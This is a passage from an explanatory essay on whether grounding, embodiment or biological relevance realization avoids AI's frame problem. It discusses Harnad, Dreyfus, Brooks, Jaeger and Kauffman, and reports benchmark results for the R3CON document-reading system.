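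## Grounding, embodiment and the claim that the problem can be avoided

McCarthy's axioms and the programs that a model synthesis architecture writes both describe a situation, and something has to decide which facts to include. Some critics think the frame problem arises from this reliance on descriptions. They hold that minds don't mainly work on descriptions, and that the problem disappears, or at least becomes much easier, for a creature that deals with the world directly.

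### Tying symbols to things

Harnad blames the frame problem on symbols that mean something only to the people who read them. Harnad thinks the sentences stored in a computer are like those in a book about bombs, which can be true but have meaning only for a reader. *Grounding Symbolic Capacity in Robotic Capacity* (Harnad, 1995) compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other entries, so someone who starts without any Chinese never learns what the words mean. *Symbol grounding* means connecting a system's symbols to things through its own perception and action, so that it doesn't need an outside interpreter.

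Harnad's remedy is to build up from sorting:

1. A robot learns from examples to tell horses from other things. A neural network finds the features that stay the same across its sensors' views of different horses.
2. The robot attaches a name to the category. It does the same for other categories, such as striped things.
3. It combines the names. Once it can pick out horses and striped things, the words "a zebra is a striped horse" are enough for it to recognise its first zebra.

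The third step is promising because it takes the robot beyond its training sample. A robot that could recognise clocks, wires and explosives might recognise its first bomb if someone had given it a one-line definition.

The first step is ordinary learning from examples, so a feature can work throughout a sample and still be the wrong one, like the surgical ink in the photographs of skin lesions. Harnad says that neural networks may fail to reach human scale at this task, in which case we would need another method. His standard is a robot whose interactions with the things its words refer to are indistinguishable from a person's.

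A robot that acts has an advantage over a system that only looks at photographs, because it can change things deliberately, which helps to reveal causes. But it learns only about the changes it tries. The CoinRun agent acted in a simulated world throughout its training and still learned the wrong rule.

A grounded system may still fail for another reason. Waymo's cars could recognise a dark traffic light and had a suitable response to it, but many still stalled during the San Francisco power cut.

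### How far text has gone

In 1993 Harnad doubted that anyone could capture knowledge with symbols alone, "be they ever so encyclopedic". Language models are a rough test of that doubt, because they learn mostly from text, and from far more of it than Cyc's developers could have written.

Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, admits that the results surprised him and, he thinks, everyone else. He still denies that ChatGPT understands anything, because it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, but he says nobody understands how it does what it does. He guesses that language has helpful regularities, which he calls benign "biases", that show up only in very large amounts of text.

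The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a well-known argument on Harnad's side in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and begins answering for one of them, with convincing small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

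A current language model could give her sensible advice, since people have written a lot about bears and sticks. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that large bodies of text mirror the world to some extent, and that language models therefore already understand language in an elementary way. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, thinks that whether they understand it depends on their internal representations, and that it is too early to dismiss them for lack of grounding.

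*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) sets aside the word "understanding" to avoid a dispute about words, and we can do the same for the frame problem. If two robots both leave the wagon alone because of the bomb, both are safe, even if only one understands what a bomb is. Harnad's diagnosis does matter in practice, because if ungrounded symbols cause the frame problem, systems trained on text should keep failing in ways that more text doesn't fix.

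The evidence on this is mixed. Advising someone who wants their car washed to walk to the car wash is the kind of mistake Harnad would expect from a system that has never seen a car get washed. But some models answered every new variant of that question correctly without any experience of driving. These models accept images as well as text, so they can't show whether text alone is enough, though image input is still far from the robotic capacity that Harnad asked for.

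Text seems able to replace a good deal of perception as a source of general knowledge, such as the fact that things on a wagon move with it. But to know what is on a particular wagon, a robot has to look, or somebody has to tell it.

### Skilled coping

Harnad wanted to keep symbols and connect them to the world, whereas Dreyfus, who drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, thought that skilled action mostly doesn't need them. In what Dreyfus called *skilled coping*, a person with the right skills sees right away what needs doing. When a pan starts to boil over, a cook in her own kitchen reaches for the knob without first taking in a set of neutral objects and working out which ones matter.

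On this view, the designers of Dennett's robots created their own problem by giving the robots facts without significance. They then needed endless rules to supply that significance.

The psychologist James Gibson had a related idea, the *affordance*, which is an action that an object makes possible for a particular creature. Renaudo, Zech and colleagues (2022), in *Computational models of affordance for robotics*, give the example of a coffee mug. A person can drink from it, a rodent can hide behind it, and an insect can land on it. Which of the mug's properties matter therefore depends on the creature's body and abilities.

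Rodney Brooks built robots that partly fit this description. From the 1980s onwards, he connected sensors to motors through simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, with no central store of facts. A robot of this kind has no record of the colour of the walls to update when it moves a wagon, so it never faces the frame problem of McCarthy and Hayes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dreyfus's complaint that such robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond to fixed features of their surroundings and not to context. A robot that stops whenever something blocks its path will stop for a plastic bag as well as for a child. Its designer has chosen in advance what it responds to, and it can't discover that something else has become important.

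In one such robot, a habit of following walls emerged that nobody had programmed. Harnad raised a different doubt, finding it hard to imagine how such habits could ever add up to the thought that a zebra is a striped horse. But he was willing to be proved wrong by a robot that could do everything people do without any symbols.

Dreyfus preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's theory of the brain, which relies on *attractors*. These are states that a system tends to settle into, as a ball dropped on uneven ground rolls into one of several hollows. In Freeman's theory, past experience shapes the ground. A new smell sets the ball moving, and the hollow where it stops corresponds to a way of responding. In this account, the brain doesn't look up any facts or apply a rule about which ones matter.

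This answers the computational problem of relevance well, because the system settles quickly however much it has experienced. It doesn't answer the epistemological problem, because past experience is a finite sample and may have shaped the system badly for a new case. For example, the system could quickly settle on "pull" when faced with a battery and a bomb that together weigh 30 kilograms.

Wheeler divides the frame problem in two. The problem within a context is how a creature acts fluently and flexibly in one kind of situation, such as making tea. The problem between contexts is how it copes with an open-ended series of situations, for example by noticing that the tea towel has caught fire and that tea no longer matters. Connections like those in Brooks's robots can do well within a context because each is built for the conditions it works in. Wheeler thinks moving between contexts requires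 a system in which each part's effect depends on what many other parts are doing.

Dreyfus argued that in unusual situations, our familiarity with how things generally behave lets us step back and work out what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that he doesn't explain how we work it out. Wheeler's proposal is more definite and explains how a system could be sensitive to context, but it doesn't explain why the system would be sensitive in the right way. BERT's structure also allows it to be sensitive to context, yet some copies of it were insensitive to word order.

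### Relevance and staying alive

In 2012 John Vervaeke and colleagues proposed *relevance realization*, a theory of how people focus on what matters. They compare relevance to fitness in biology. No trait makes an animal fit in every environment, and no feature is relevant in every situation. Biologists can still explain how animals become fit, by describing a process that keeps adjusting them to their surroundings. Vervaeke and colleagues wanted to explain relevance the same way.

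The process they describe balances opposing strategies. A robot can concentrate on one thing or spread its attention, and it can use the route it knows or explore others. Neither strategy in a pair is always better, so the robot keeps shifting effort between them according to how well it is doing.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, think this account doesn't go deep enough. Vervaeke is one of them. They object that it takes a creature's goals for granted and still treats the balancing as a computation. Their own conclusion is that no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization. The argument goes roughly like this:

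1. A living thing faces an open-ended collection of features that could matter, and nobody can specify that collection in advance as a mathematical set.
2. Relevant features have no property in common that would let us define them as a class.
3. Nobody can deduce from one relevant feature what the others are.
4. Searching for the relevant features doesn't help, because someone would have to set the limits of that search, which would require another search, and so on without end.
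5. An algorithm works only within a frame that somebody has supplied, whether directly or through its training.
6. Living things nevertheless manage to pick out what is relevant.
7. So picking out what is relevant can't be entirely a matter of following an algorithm.

Jaeger and colleagues say that algorithms operate in a "small world", where everything is well defined, as in chess. Living things have to turn a "large world" into a small one before they can reason about it.

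They explain how living things do this by starting from the need to stay alive. A cell constantly rebuilds itself from materials around it and dies if it stops. This gives it a goal that nobody assigned, and things matter to it because they help or hinder that goal. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison is already picking out what is relevant, without thinking about either.

A machine, by contrast, gets its goals from its makers. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that putting a program in a robot's body would not change this. He and Harnad agree that manipulating symbols isn't enough, but Jaeger would consider Harnad's remedy insufficient.

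### Uses that nobody can list

The first three premises have their clearest illustration in Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*. You can use a screwdriver to turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door shut or scrape putty off a window. You can tie it to a stick and spear a fish, then rent out the spear for a share of the catch. Kauffman and Roli ask how many uses it has, and make three claims about them:

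- The number is indefinite. You can short an electrical connection with a screwdriver today, but nobody could have done so in 1265, and nobody knows what uses people will find in the next 1,000 years.
- The uses have no natural order.
- You can't deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell you that its corners can crack coconuts.

They conclude that the uses of a thing do not form a set, and that no mathematical theory based on sets can predict which new uses will evolve. They also consider whether an approximate theory might do, but answer that without a list of the possibilities, we can't assign probabilities to them or estimate how wrong we are.

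The examples are convincing evidence that nobody will finish a list of uses for a screwdriver, just as nobody finished McCarthy's list of things that could stop a boat from crossing a river. The argument against machines needs a further step, from the claim that nobody can list the uses in advance to the conclusion that no algorithm can deal with them. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) takes that step in two sentences of its summary.

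### Can an algorithm cope without a list?

An algorithm doesn't usually need a list of the cases it will handle. A pocket calculator, for example, contains no list of sums. Similarly, a few properties of an object can be enough for a program to judge many possible uses. A program that could estimate an object's length, stiffness and weight could judge whether the object would wedge a door shut, even if nobody had ever used it that way.

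Kauffman and Roli could reply that a rule defines all the sums in advance, whereas some uses depend on things that don't exist yet. Neither a program written in 1265 nor the people alive then could have mentioned short circuits. Both would have had to learn about electricity later, and the argument doesn't show that only the people could have done so.

Premise 5 has a similar weakness. A program that gets its information from a camera works within a fixed format, a grid of coloured dots. But that format doesn't limit it to things its designers knew about, because a camera can photograph a tool that somebody invents next year. Living things have fixed formats too. A bacterium can detect only the chemicals it has receptors for. Its descendants may evolve new receptors over many generations, but engineers can also fit a robot with new sensors.

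The claim about probability is also too strong. The Good–Turing estimate gave the robot's designers a probability for new kinds of load without a list of the possible kinds. Kauffman and Roli would be right to object that the estimate relies on errands coming from a stable source, and that evolution has no such stability. For a robot in one office building, the assumption may be close enough to true.

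The most serious difficulty is that premises 4 and 6 apply different standards. If living things had to specify the limits of every search before they began, they would face the same regress as an algorithm. Jaeger and colleagues escape this by pointing out that a bacterium acts from a habit inherited from ancestors that survived. But a trained network avoids the regress in much the same way. Jaeger and colleagues accept that the bacterium's habit can go wrong, because outside the laboratory food isn't always where sugar is most concentrated. So living things pick out what is relevant only imperfectly, after a long but finite history of trial and error. Showing that no machine could do this completely doesn't show that no machine could do it as well as living things do.

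Jaeger and colleagues allow that an algorithm could mimic relevance realization, and claim only that such an algorithm will always miss something in the world. This makes their conclusion more plausible but less relevant to the frame problem for learners, which is about acting correctly. A robot that mimicked good judgement well enough to leave the bomb alone would have done what its designers wanted.

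They also write that algorithms can't solve problems that their rules don't already contain, "explicitly or implicitly". Yet recent models have done well at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. The claim could still hold if their training implicitly contained the solutions, but if every success is explained this way, the claim can't be used to predict what a machine will fail to do.

Their point about goals still holds despite these objections. An explosion counts as a mistake in the robot's training records only if the designers label it as one, and nothing inside the robot would correct them if they forgot. A creature that has to keep itself alive has at least one standard that its designers can't leave out. But it can't work out which wagons are dangerous from that standard alone, and many animals have died investigating something new.

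López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, take up the same biological ideas but try to make them testable. They ask whether a system can rebuild the variables it tracks, its ways of measuring and acting, and the standards it goes by, instead of working within a fixed set. They treat this ability as something to look for in both artificial and living systems. Testing for it seems a better way to settle the matter than an argument that rules out all algorithms in advance.

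### A reading procedure based on the theory

In September 2026, computer scientists at the University of Washington turned relevance realization into an algorithm. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) describes R3CON, a system that answers questions about collections of documents too large for a language model to read at once. The paper cites both the 2012 theory and the paper by Jaeger and colleagues, an unexpected source for an algorithm.

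They take from the theory the ideas that relevance depends on the task and that it can change as a reader learns more. They illustrate this with Bram Stoker's novel *Dracula*, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. Their example question is how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. A cutting reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel. In the ship's log, the captain writes that he plans to tie his hands to the wheel. Only someone who has read both can tell that the corpse is the captain's.

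R3CON works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each document with the question in mind and summarises what it contributes to the answer.
2. It reads each document again, this time with the summaries of all the others. It doesn't see its own earlier summary of that document, so it can interpret the document afresh.
3. It designs a structure to suit the question, such as a table of deaths with their causes and the evidence for them, and fills it in from the original documents.
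4. An agent that can write and run code works out the answer from the summaries and the structure.

R3CON found all 13 of Dracula's victims, while each of the nine systems it competed with missed some. Theologitis and colleagues then tested it on two standard collections of questions, CorpusQA and Loong, using the same language model for R3CON and nearly all its competitors:

| System | CorpusQA accuracy (%) | Loong accuracy (%) |
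|---|---|---|
| Best competing system | 50.8 | 29.0 |
| R3CON | 70.6 | 37.4 |
| R3CON without the two rounds of summaries | 52.6 | 24.0 |
| R3CON without the structure | 63.2 | 33.0 |

The gains over the best competitor are about 20 and 8 percentage points, and most of the improvement depends on the summaries. In a separate comparison on CorpusQA, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used a much stronger model and scored 70 per cent, at 3.7 times the cost.

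It is less clear that rereading accounts for the benefit. Theologitis and colleagues report that using fewer rounds reduces accuracy only slightly. They normally use two, so fewer means one, and in the first round the model has no summaries of other documents to use. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reading each document with the question in mind. This supports the idea that relevance depends on the task more than the idea that it emerges through repeated interaction. The Dracula example shows that rereading can matter, but it is only one example.

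R3CON shows that an algorithm can change what it treats as relevant based on what it reads elsewhere. It doesn't refute Jaeger and colleagues, because somebody gives it the question and a fixed collection of documents, and the test has a correct answer. In their terms, people have turned a large world into a small one before R3CON starts. A test closer to their concern would give a system the same letters and diaries without any question, and check whether it detected that the ship's crew kept disappearing.
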